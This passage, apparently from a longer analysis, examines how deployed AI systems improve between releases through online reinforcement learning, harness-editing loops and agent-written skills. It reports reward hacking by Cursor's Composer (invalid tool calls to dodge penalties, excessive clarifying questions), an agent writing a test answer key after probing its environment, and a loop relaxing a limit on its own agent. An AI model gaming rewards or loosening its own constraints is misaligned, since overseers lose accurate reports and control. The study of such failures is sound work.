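Cursor has tried to make retraining itself nearly as quick as these measures, and each cycle of its live training takes about five hours. While people use the current model, Cursor's editor records how they respond to its work, and the company gathers billions of tokens from these interactions. Software converts the responses into rewards. If a programmer keeps an edit, for example, that counts in favour of whatever the model did to produce it. The training program uses the rewards to calculate how to adjust all the weights,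 and Cursor then tests whether the new version has got worse at anything important. If it hasn't, the company releases it to users and starts again.

The speed matters for technical as well as commercial reasons. This kind of reinforcement learning works best when the answers being scored come from the current version of the model. After each adjustment, the old answers are a slightly worse guide to what the new model would do, so Cursor collects new ones.

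An earlier post explains the arithmetic with a simpler model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Tab can either show a suggestion or stay silent. Suppose Cursor wants it to show only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It can assign a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

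0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show a suggestion only in those cases. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, because suggestions differ in length and can lead to further suggestions elsewhere in the file. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. Training on very recent use mainly changed the model's tendencies, specifically when it offers suggestions.

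Composer, the larger coding model with the five-hour cycle, made the modest gains mentioned earlier, and it also responded 10.3% faster.

One problem in this training arose because Cursor at first threw out any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

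In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a bad score by not editing. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of this was welcome, since a programmer may want a question before a big change. But the reward never made a question worse than an edit that might fail, so the rate of editing kept falling until Cursor noticed it in its monitoring and changed the reward. The bug-sorting agent lacked this habit of asking questions. A small error in a reward can make a model ask far too many, and a careless fix could presumably train it to stop asking.

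Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this sort of gaming harder to get away with. In a simulated exercise, cheating just earns the model a higher score, but a programmer whose program is broken will complain. This is convincing for code, which either works or doesn't, but less so for conversation. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its release liked it, and their ratings had contributed to the problem in training. When users like a fault, faster training on their reactions would make it worse sooner.

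Live training also needs heavy use. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per cycle, so an event that occurs once in a million requests appears about 25 to 33 times. The signal from users is noisy, and Composer needs large batches of data to make progress. If an agent sorts a few hundred bug reports a day at one company, its developer would almost never see a rare mistake, let alone enough examples to train on. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, but each would have less data to learn from.

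Longer tasks also slow the cycle. If an agent works for six hours before anyone looks at the result, the developer has to wait at least that long for feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished job. The developer also has to fit testing into each cycle. A few hours are enough to run a fixed set of coding problems, but not for the weeks of attempted attacks that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6. A developer whose model could do serious damage would therefore have to test each small update less thoroughly or update the model much less often.

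Cursor also has an advantage because it makes both the model and the editor, and can see whether users keep an edit. A developer that only sells access to a model often can't see what its customers do with the answers.

### When users switch

Retraining corrects a model only for customers who switch to the new version. Cawley reports from Vercel's data that a model's use has a half-life of six weeks, which suggests that many customers switch quickly, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If use fell by half every six weeks from its peak, a quarter of it would remain after 12 weeks and an eighth after 18, and the average stay would be about 60 days. That is close to the interval between Opus releases, so for these customers the delay in switching would be comparable to the wait for a new model.

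New models can also become popular quickly. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was among the most used models two weeks after its release. But Vercel's gateway lets programmers send requests to many different models, and its customers presumably chose it partly to make switching easy. A hospital or bank that has to approve each new model would switch more slowly.

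Fast switching also differs somewhat from fast correction. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, finds that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, another such gateway, go to models below the state of the art. The six models that handle most of that traffic reach about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Fable 5. These cheaper models needn't be old. But a user who switches between them for the price often switches developers too, and the new developer doesn't have what the first one learned from that user's complaints.

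A model that only its developer can run stays in use until the developer retires it at the latest, and how long that takes depends on the product. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI decides which models people see. 新智元 reports that GPT-5.5 was due to leave both on 14 October, 174 days after its launch. Companies that build on a model through its programming interface usually get longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* commits the company to keeping that model available until at least 9 June 2027, a year after its release, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* commits it to keeping the successor available until at least 1 September 2027. Fable 5's training data ends in January 2026. A company could therefore still be using Fable 5 on its earliest retirement date, when the model's newest data would be more than 16 months old, even though Anthropic released a successor with newer data 84 days after Fable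 5.

Companies have good reasons to want that much time. 新智元 describes requests that worked with Opus 5 but returned errors with Opus 5.5, because the new model no longer accepted one of the old settings. The default effort level had also changed. Companies have to retest a working agent before moving it to a new model, and an agent with a large store of skills and notes needs more testing. The agents that have accumulated the most skills and notes between releases may therefore be among the slowest to switch.

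When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, no retirement date applies. The developer can release a better version and recommend it, but it can't delete copies on other people's computers or force their owners to update. These open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) puts it at 56% in August, though at only 14% of the spending. Much of this traffic runs on the machines of hosting companies, which can replace an old version when a new one comes out, so the 56% doesn't measure how much use is beyond correction. But if someone runs a private copy and never replaces it, the lag in correcting it keeps growing, however often the developer retrains.

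### Deliberate delays

Developers also deliberately slowed their own work in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI published a post about pacing the development of models with critical cyber capabilities. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on the third day of that pause. An eleven-day pause early in development need not delay models that are nearly finished, though it may delay later ones.

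Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. This postpones a new base model and its new capabilities, but Anthropic can still redo the post-training of its existing models. It could therefore keep correcting their habits at the same pace, or faster if staff have more time for it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research, which doesn't lengthen the wait for customers.

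A delay between training and release has a different effect because it adds directly to d. If Anthropic tested every finished Opus for two more weeks before release, but still released one every 57 days, each model would reach users with data two weeks older. In the GPT-4o case, the delay would have been worthwhile if OpenAI had used it to test for sycophancy. Two more weeks of the tests OpenAI was already running would probably have led to the same wrong decision.

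## What a system gains while its weights stay the same

A company can keep improving its harness while it waits two months for the next Opus, or nearly a year for the next Haiku. Researchers were already trying to measure how much such improvements add in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results for techniques such as giving a model a web browser, showing it a few solved examples, or generating many answers and choosing the best.

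The results came from different tests, and five more points on a maths exam may be a larger or smaller improvement than five more on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each result into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model using an amount of computing C, and a technique then raises the model's score. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated amount of computing needed to train a model to the higher score without the technique.

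For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on arithmetic and factual questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Any extra training usually took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, although some techniques made the model use a hundred times as much computing to run.

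Many of these techniques, including Toolformer's, involved some extra training, so their gains don't count as gains on fixed weights. Among those that needed none, asking the model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests but cost about ten times as much to run. An agent that searched through possible programs had a gain of more than 10 on one coding test but cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one with 20 times the training, because more training tends to help with nearly everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with sums.

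The survey measures the size of each gain but not how long it took to achieve. Eli and Joel tried to project the gains forward in *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, and they admit to a lot of guesswork. Later researchers have run controlled experiments in which the weights stay fixed and software makes many of the improvements. They report how many tasks an agent passes, which is easier to measure than a compute-equivalent gain but harder to compare between tests.

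### A loop that edits its own harness

In the bug-sorting example, a programmer explained each mistake and somebody approved each edit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built a loop that does without either of them:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and the software saves a transcript of each attempt.
2. The software groups the failures by cause. Two attempts may both run out of time, one because of a slow download and the other because the agent kept repeating a broken command. These go into different groups because they need different repairs.
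3. The same model reads a summary of the groups and proposes several small edits to its harness, each aimed at one kind of failure.
4. The software tests each edited harness on the original tasks, called held-in, and on held-out tasks, whose transcripts the model never sees.
5. It keeps an edit only if the score rises on at least one of the two sets and doesn't fall on the other. It then combines the successful edits, and the loop starts again.

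Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with three Chinese models on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has command-line tasks, SWE-bench Verified has real bugs from published software, and AppWorld has errands in simulated apps for things like payments and music. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed before and after the loop.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
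|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

Every combination improved, but GLM-5's result on AppWorld stands out. It came mostly from two rules, which required the agent to fetch every page of a list before changing anything and to distinguish requests for action from requests for information. In one payments task, GLM-5 had looked only at the first page of transactions and added a written answer that the task didn't call for. With the new rules, it changed all 12 records it was supposed to change and left the answer blank.

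The agents at IBM had also written themselves a rule about pages of results, which caused one agent to fail. Self-Harness is less prone to this problem because it tests each rule before keeping it. But the model could presumably have fetched the other pages all along, and leaving the answer blank partly reflects knowledge of how AppWorld marks its tasks. Much of the 40-point gain came from correcting habits, although it would still help a user who wanted 12 records changed.

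The starting harness was also deliberately minimal, with a short prompt and basic tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A company that had used an agent for months would probably have told it to fetch every page already. So these results measure the improvement from a minimal harness to a decent one, and a company that already has a decent harness should expect a smaller improvement.

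Zhang and colleagues used the held-out tasks to decide which edits to keep, so the final scores are probably also a little too high. With only 66 held-out attempts on SWE-bench Verified, luck can easily move a score by around six points. If a model proposed ten edits that did nothing, the best of them might score nine points above its true level, and the loop could keep it. A fresh set of tasks, used only once at the end, would avoid this.

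GLM-5's held-out score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, a gain of one success in 66 attempts that could well be luck. On AppWorld, its successes on held-out tasks rose from 74 to 140 out of 180, which is too large an increase to be due to chance.

### Skills written by people and by agents

A loop like this mostly changes how an agent goes about its work. Skills can also give it specialist knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much skills help on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task came with human-written skills and a program to mark the result. Agents attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

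In one task, agents had to use American streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a threshold or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

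On three of those combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills.

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by people | Skills written by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

An agent was told to read the task and write skills for it without solving it. A fresh copy of the agent then attempted the task with those skills. The skills made results worse, and Li and colleagues read some of the transcripts to find out why. In 10 of the 12 transcripts they checked from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skills. In Claude Code, both stages shared one run, and writing the skills sometimes used up the time for the task.

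When an agent did use its own skills, it sometimes trusted them too much. One skill included a firm instruction to treat a scanned object's measurements as millimetres. The agent converted them without checking, and its answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The task was apparently ambiguous, since Li and colleagues later changed the marking program to accept that reading too. The clearest success wasn't encouraging either, because the skill was an answer key that the agent had written after looking around the test environment and finding exactly what the marking program would check.

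These agents wrote instructions for work they had not tried, and they could not test the instructions. The experiment is strong evidence against writing skills this way, but it doesn't settle whether agents can write good ones.

The figures for skills written by people are probably too high for ordinary use. The reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the best quarter of those available. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

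The number of public skills would be a particularly bad measure of progress. Li and colleagues counted 37,000 in January 2026 and about two million later, but agents did not become 54 times as capable in that time. The later count also includes duplicates, because some skills appear in several collections. More text doesn't reliably help even on a single task. Scores rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, by 10 on tasks with four or more, and by less than a point on the five tasks with the longest skills.

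### Testing a skill before keeping it

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents write skills after seeing how the work went wrong. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, running in Codex, on 83 tasks from SkillsBench. Without skills, the model passed 45.5% of attempts. Skills it wrote for itself in the old way again lowered the pass rate, to 42.9%. Skills written by people raised it to 56.4%, and skills from the new method raised it to 60.7%.

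The method begins with a nearly empty skill. One agent attempts a practice task, and a second agent reads the transcript and the marking program's output to find the action that caused the failure. The second agent then edits the skill, predicts what the edit will fix, and writes down a result that would disprove the prediction. The new version goes through a test, and a reviewer that has not seen the editor's reasoning can reject it. The reviewer rejects versions that change nothing important and versions that the working agent never opened, which was a common problem in SkillsBench. The editor can also rewrite a skill's description to make agents more likely to open it. It can create up to four versions of each skill.

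In one task, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D model. It exported the individual pieces correctly but put the combined pieces in the wrong place. The editor traced the error to positions measured relative to a larger part instead of the whole scene, and added a conversion script to the skill. The agent failed every test attempt with the original skill and passed all five with the new one.

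The editor's instructions are also a skill, and Tao and colleagues used the same method to improve them. The editor detected that it had been accepting new versions that scored no better than the old ones and left the original fault in place. It added a stricter rule, which allows a tied version only if the transcript shows progress on that fault. With the original instructions, the method reached 55.9%, about the same as skills written by people. The improved instructions added the other 4.8 points. Most of the advantage over ordinary self-written skills therefore came from practice, diagnosis and testing, and a smaller part came from improving the method itself.

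The comparison is not entirely fair to people, because the editor could read the marking programs and model solutions for its practice tasks, whereas people wrote their skills independently of the benchmark. The people's skills also remained better in some specialist fields, including cybersecurity, natural science and finance. In cybersecurity, agents using them passed 68.6% of attempts, compared with 51.4% for agents using the refined skills. An agent may be able to tell from a failed attempt that its coordinates are wrong, but not which convention specialists in a field would expect.

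### Strong models building for weak ones

In these experiments, an agent improved its own harness or skills. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger models instead built harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which answered questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The builder could practise on 195 questions, and the researchers then ran its harness on the full set of 3,900.

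GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% on its own and 76% across 57 runs with a harness. It reached 91% with the best harness, which GPT-5.5 built. GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, scored 62% without a harness. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own harness, its score rose by only about 20 points.

The baseline was very weak. GPT-5.4-mini scored 50% on one of the four tests, where questions had two possible answers, and 41% on another, which is worse than tossing a coin. Qian and colleagues used a simple prompt, and some of the model's errors came from confusion about the answer format.

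The better harnesses also answered many of the questions without the model. In the best one, ordinary code answered 86% of them. In one of the tests, it is usually clear whether a character saw an event, so a program can often work out what the character believes. Another harness, written by Opus 4.7, scored 88% using only code, with no contribution from GPT-5.4-mini. The system had still become more capable, but only at answering questions of this kind.

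When Qian and colleagues used the same builders with a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average gain fell from 26 points to 11. Gemini did worse with the harness than without it in 9 of 20 pairings of a builder and a test. Extra rules seem to have interfered with answers it would otherwise have got right.

This kind of transfer complicates the earlier calculation, which treated the accumulation rate, v, as independent of releases. If a developer releases a better builder, customers can use it to improve systems that still run on old weights. A release can therefore correct one model while increasing the backlog of another.

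### Weak starting points and narrow tests

Weak baselines also affect older results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified after a light effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% after a thorough effort. The same study predicts smaller differences for the best current models because they should need less help.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) supports that prediction for agents that build machine-learning systems. When capable models had a plain coding harness, adding a separate planner or several cooperating workers often made the results worse. This may be because developers now train models inside such harnesses, so the models have learned to plan and recover from errors on their own.

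Skills fit this pattern less well. In SkillsBench, the model with the lowest starting score, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4 points from skills, while GPT-5.5 gained 16 points in one harness and 20 in another. A strong model may not need to be told to check its work, but it still needs information about which method an agency requires or what a company means by a label. A weak model may be unable to follow the instructions in a skill. If this is right, the largest remaining gains for the best models will come from information about particular jobs, which developers are less likely to see and train on.

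Gains on fixed weights also vary widely by type of work. The same loop raised GLM-5's pass rate by 41 points on AppWorld, 11 on Terminal-Bench and less than 4 on SWE-bench Verified, so the lag calculation needs a separate v for each type.

### How quickly the gains arrive

Calculating the speed of these gains also requires knowing how long they took, but none of the four experiments has a reported running time in hours or days.

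| Study | Gain with fixed weights, in percentage points | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.5 to 40.6 | No running time or cost given |
| Li and colleagues, skills written by people | 4.1 to 25.7 | No writing time given |
| Tao and colleagues | 15.2 on average | 8.7 million tokens read and 66,000 written per skill |
| Qian and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.5 on average | Typically five rounds of practice on 195 questions, with no hours or cost given |

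An experiment's settings can still limit how long it took. In the Self-Harness tests on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, each attempt had to finish within an hour, so a lab with enough machines to run all 200 attempts at once could test an edit in about an hour.

Token counts allow a rougher estimate for Skill∞. Assuming a model writes 50 tokens a second, it needs about 22 minutes to write 66,000 tokens. All 83 skills, plus the work of improving the editor's instructions, would take about 35 hours if the agents worked one at a time. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, reading would cost about $820, and probably less because most of the text was repeated and providers usually charge less for repeated text.

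The agents also have to wait for programs to run and tests to finish. Even if this made the whole process ten times slower, it would take about two weeks, a quarter of the average interval between Opus releases. The wait for training could be much longer. Opus models have averaged 98 days from data cutoff to release and 57 days between releases. At those averages, if someone finished a set of skills just after one cutoff, it would be in use for about five months before a model trained on any of that use could be released.

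Most companies could not match this pace, because the experiments relied on tasks that a program could mark immediately. The company with the bug-sorting agent would have to wait for its maintainers to correct enough labels, then set some aside for testing. If they corrected ten labels a day, it would take almost three weeks to collect the 195 examples that each builder in the GPT-5.4-mini experiment had from the start. The results of work such as legal advice or long-term planning may not be clear for months, so an agent doing that work would improve much more slowly, however quickly it could edit its own instructions.

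## Whether those gains level off, outlast the model or enter its training

If an agent improves by 20 points in its first month and then stops, the developer has a backlog of only 20 points, however slowly it retrains. The backlog keeps growing only if the agent keeps improving and its improvements still work after the company switches to a newer model. A release reduces the backlog only if training can incorporate what the agent gained outside the weights. Researchers tested all three conditions in 2026, mostly in separate experiments.

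### Where one loop stopped improving

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, let a harness edit itself until the edits stopped helping. They used DeepPlanning, a benchmark in which an agent plans a multi-day trip by looking up flights, hotels and distances, and a program scores the plan against the trip's requirements. The harness edited itself using 48 development tasks, and the team held out the other 72 for the final test.

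In each round, a stronger model called Kimi K3 read a report on the agent's runs and proposed two edits to the harness. The software tested both, kept the better one if it passed, and then retested the new harness from scratch, because the winning score could be partly luck. In round 10, for example, the winning edit scored 0.327 in the first test and 0.288 in the retest.

On the held-out tasks, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights improved from 0.16 to 0.30, and one with 9 billion improved from 0.32 to 0.44. On the development tasks, most of the 9-billion model's improvement came in the first round, when its score rose from 0.305 to 0.377. It had reached 0.390 by the third round, and the next four edits all scored worse than the harness they were meant to replace. Tian and colleagues treat any difference below 0.035 as noise, so the gain after the first round could be luck.

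The smaller model's progress was less even. It reached 0.221 after two rounds and only 0.225 after five, then climbed to 0.282 by the eighth and finished at 0.292 after thirteen. An estimate of its ceiling made at round five would have been much too low.

The scoring helps explain why the loop stalled. A run that delivers no plan scores zero, so the overall score is the share of runs that deliver a plan multiplied by the average score of those plans. The 4-billion model began at 59% × 0.266, or about 0.156. If every run had delivered a plan but the average plan had been no better, the score would have reached only 0.266. The model finished at 88% × 0.332, or about 0.292. The higher average seems mostly to reflect which tasks now got a plan, because scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 on tasks that the model completed both with the full harness and without any harness.

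A program also sorted the failed runs by cause. The 4-billion-parameter model initially got stuck repeating itself or ran out of steps in 64% of runs, and the loop cut this to 37%. But runs that delivered a poor plan without either fault rose from 10% to 28%. Many runs that previously got stuck now ended in a poor plan. In the larger model, stuck runs fell from 39% to 17%, while poor plans barely changed, from 27% to 25%.

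Tian and colleagues trace this to the report that Kimi K3 read. It began with figures about process, such as how often the harness had stepped in, and never summarised which requirements the plans had broken. About a quarter of the 9-billion-parameter model's answers contained several competing drafts of the plan, and this was as common at the end as at the start because nothing in the report drew attention to it. They conclude that the ceiling is specific to this loop. But when they later put the missing summary at the top of the report for another model, Gemma 4 12B, that model gained only 0.012 on held-out tasks, which is within the noise, so better evidence may not be enough if the model can't plan any better.

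The team ran the loop nine times, on eight models. Five runs gained between 0.05 and 0.14 on the development tasks, though the smallest of these gains was within noise. Gemma's gain was too small to count, and three small models gained nothing. A harness can help a model deliver a plan, but the plans these three delivered were poor. MiniCPM5-2B delivered plans in 71% of runs instead of 61%, but their average score fell from 0.173 to 0.156, which cancelled the benefit. Spark-X2.5-4B made fewer unsupported claims but produced more poor plans. Ministral-3-8B already seldom got stuck, so the loop had little to repair.

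Most of these models are far smaller than the ones companies buy for difficult work. Kimi K3 itself gained 0.049 on the held-out tasks when it used one of the evolved harnesses, mainly because its plans got better. Nobody continued the loop on Kimi K3, so the experiment doesn't show where a strong model's gains would level off.

### Whether other loops level off too

Early peaks also occur with stronger models. *HarnessX* (2026) improved scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but on SWE-bench Verified every agent did best in the second or third round. In another case, the score fell 14 points in round seven after many similar edits, then recovered two rounds later.

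An improvement loop can reach a higher plateau if it updates the faults it checks for. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), several methods improved quickly on office tasks and then stalled, while one that updated its list of likely faults as it repaired the old ones kept improving in later rounds.

The largest gain comes from *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a system from the software company Salesforce that keeps many versions of a harness and tries to combine the best. It raised GPT-5.5's success on 1,260 web tasks from 43.5% to 93.0%, keeping 26 edits and undoing 36. Some of this gain came from relaxing a rule. The original instructions told the agent to act only through the visible page, but the evolved ones let it call the application's internal functions when no visible control would do the job. By the team's audit, forbidden shortcuts fell from 23.5% of runs to 1.4%,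 so the new rule seems to have worked well. Still, the loop that relaxed this limit on the agent was rewarded for finishing tasks.

A loop can also seem to keep improving when it is mostly learning its practice tasks. In another DarwinX experiment, the practice score rose from about 50% to 100%, while Opus 4.8 went from solving 25 of 41 held-out tasks to 28.

There may be simpler ways to get the same scores. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared harness loops with using the same amount of computing for more attempts at each task. The loops did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but they did better on puzzle games. This gives companies a good reason to try extra attempts first. The two methods affect the lag differently, however, because extra attempts produce nothing the system can reuse on the next task.

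### Moving a harness to a newer model

In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) at the business-software company ServiceNow tested whether an improved harness still helps after a model upgrade. They used GPT-5.4 both to do the tasks and to write the harness edits. The tasks came from three benchmarks. ITBench has 40 recorded computer-system failures for the agent to diagnose, EnterpriseOps-Gym has 103 IT-support jobs, and AutomationBench has 100 finance jobs.

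The loop accepted 21 edits across the three benchmarks. Some edits fixed tools, for instance by removing empty values that a server would reject. Others documented local rules or moved date and money calculations into ordinary code. The team then froze each harness and gave it to other models, including GPT-5.4's successor, GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, original harness | GPT-5.4, new harness | GPT-5.5, original harness | GPT-5.5, new harness |
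|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 40.0% | 75.0% | 50.8% | 78.7% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 23.3% | 43.7% | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| AutomationBench | 57.1% | 83.2% | 59.6% | 84.9% |

On ITBench, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 with the original harness would have added 10.8 points. Adopting the new harness with GPT-5.4 would have added 35.0 points, and switching to GPT-5.5 after that would have added only 3.7 more.

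The same harness added 27.9 points to GPT-5.5's score, so about 80% of the original gain remained after the switch. The share was 97% on AutomationBench and 52% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where GPT-5.5 also ran at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.4. The 3.7-point figure is imprecise because ITBench has so few tasks that each is worth 2.5 points. Even GPT-5.4-mini scored 79.4% with the new harness, slightly more than GPT-5.5.

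The original harness was also rather weak. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, OpenAI's Codex scored 41.7% without any adaptation, so switching to it would have gained about 18 of the 20 points. On ITBench, a different harness with automatically tuned prompts scored 13.8 points below the evolved one, or about 61%. Against that score, the improvement is 14 points instead of 35, not much more than the gain from GPT-5.5 alone. These comparisons are rough because the rival harnesses differ in many ways. But the gains available from a standard product are also the ones that training is most likely to have covered, since OpenAI trains its coding models for the Codex harness.

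Other transfers were less successful. *HarnessCompass* (2026) moved a harness from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and raised Sonnet's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one security agent's model lowered another model's success by 12.2 points. A weaker model gained 24.5 points from the same harness, but 32.2 points from a harness built for it.

What the harness contains seems to matter. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, evolved harnesses on a 9-billion-weight model and then gave them to the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol:

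| Type of task | Gain for the original model, in points | Gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| AppWorld | 21.4 | −1.8 |
| Chemistry | 26.0 | 16.0 |

The spreadsheet and AppWorld harnesses mainly supplied working habits, such as inspecting a file before editing it. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 96.4% on AppWorld, so it had little to gain from these habits. The chemistry harness also added knowledge about reactions and a tool for checking molecules, and most of its gain survived. This fits the earlier suggestion that strong models still gain from job-specific information.

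Companies revise a harness when they change models. *Build or Adopt?* (2026), a study of software testing at Volvo, explains that a new model may declare a job finished earlier than the old one did, or repeat an action that the old one didn't. Engineers who maintain their own harness have to revise it for each model generation they adopt, while those who use a general-purpose harness leave most of this work to its vendor.

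Zhang, Dai and colleagues say they have not measured how much of a harness remains useful after a change of model, or whether a loop that starts from the old harness recovers faster than one that starts from scratch. StarHarness partly answers the first question, for one upgrade within one model family. The second is still open, and its answer determines whether a company must repeat all of the improvement work at each release or only a small part.

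### Turning an agent's runs into training data

A developer can train a model on its own runs under a better harness. Tian and colleagues ran each model 8 or 12 times on every development task with the evolved harness and kept up to three high-scoring runs per task, for a total of 82 runs from the smaller model and 98 from the larger. They then trained each model to produce what it had written at each step of those runs, given what it had seen. To save computing, they trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the original weights unchanged.

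They then took the evolved harness away and tested the trained models under the original one:

| Model and weights | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before training | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| 4 billion, after training | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| 9 billion, before training | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| 9 billion, after training | 0.454 | 0.449 |

Training added about 0.13 to each model's score on the held-out tasks, roughly as much as the evolved harness had added. The smaller model scored even higher with both training and the harness. The larger one gained nothing when the harness was added back, presumably because it no longer needed the lessons in it. Training also cut its share of poor plans from 28% to 5%, which the harness loop had not done. The table shows the better of two adapters for each model, and other versions of the training added between 0.04 and 0.16.

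To check that the content of the runs mattered, the team trained another adapter on shuffled data, in which each step was paired with an answer from somewhere else. The 9-billion-parameter model's held-out score fell by 0.227, and it took 52 to 65 turns per task instead of 19. This rules out the explanation that extra training in this format helps whatever its content. It doesn't show that the runs had to come from the better harness, since training on the model's best runs under the old one might also improve it.

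The training failed on a second benchmark, WebArena-Lite, which has tasks on working copies of websites. The loop had raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on 117 unseen tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. On the development tasks, most of the gain came from one edit, which showed the model the last two web pages instead of one. The model was then trained on 157 successful runs, in which it had used two pages, and returned to the original harness, which showed it only one. It scored 0.216 or 0.231, no better than before.

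Tian and colleagues infer that training can absorb edits that change what a model writes, but that the harness must keep supplying anything that changes what the model sees. They have only one benchmark of each kind, so the rule is plausible but needs more tests. If it holds, a developer could train the bug-sorting agent to search for duplicates, but the harness would still have to supply last week's notes about the code.

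Training on other people's runs is harder, because each harness has its own tools. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol solve chemistry tasks under a specialised harness and trained the 9-billion-parameter model on the results. The model's success rate under a plain harness fell from 12% to 3%, mostly because it kept calling tools that the plain harness lacked. Training worked better when a second agent read the specialised harness's guidance and corrected the model one step at a time, using only the plain harness's tools. This raised average success on the three types of task from 23.3% to 44.3% without the specialised harnesses. The untrained model averaged 41.7% with them. The trained model picked up working habits more easily than chemistry. On the chemistry tasks it reached 30%, compared with 38% with the specialised harness.

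Those averages come from a separate model for each type of task. When Ye and colleagues trained one model on all three types, it averaged 35.8%. This problem is much harder for a large developer because it sells the same few models to customers in thousands of trades.

The harness may also have changed by the time the new weights arrive. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on an agent for live shopping broadcasts, warns that a model which memorises one version of its harness becomes outdated whenever the harness improves. The report's solution is to train the model on many versions of the harness, so that it learns to read whatever harness it is given.

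### When training goes beyond the harness

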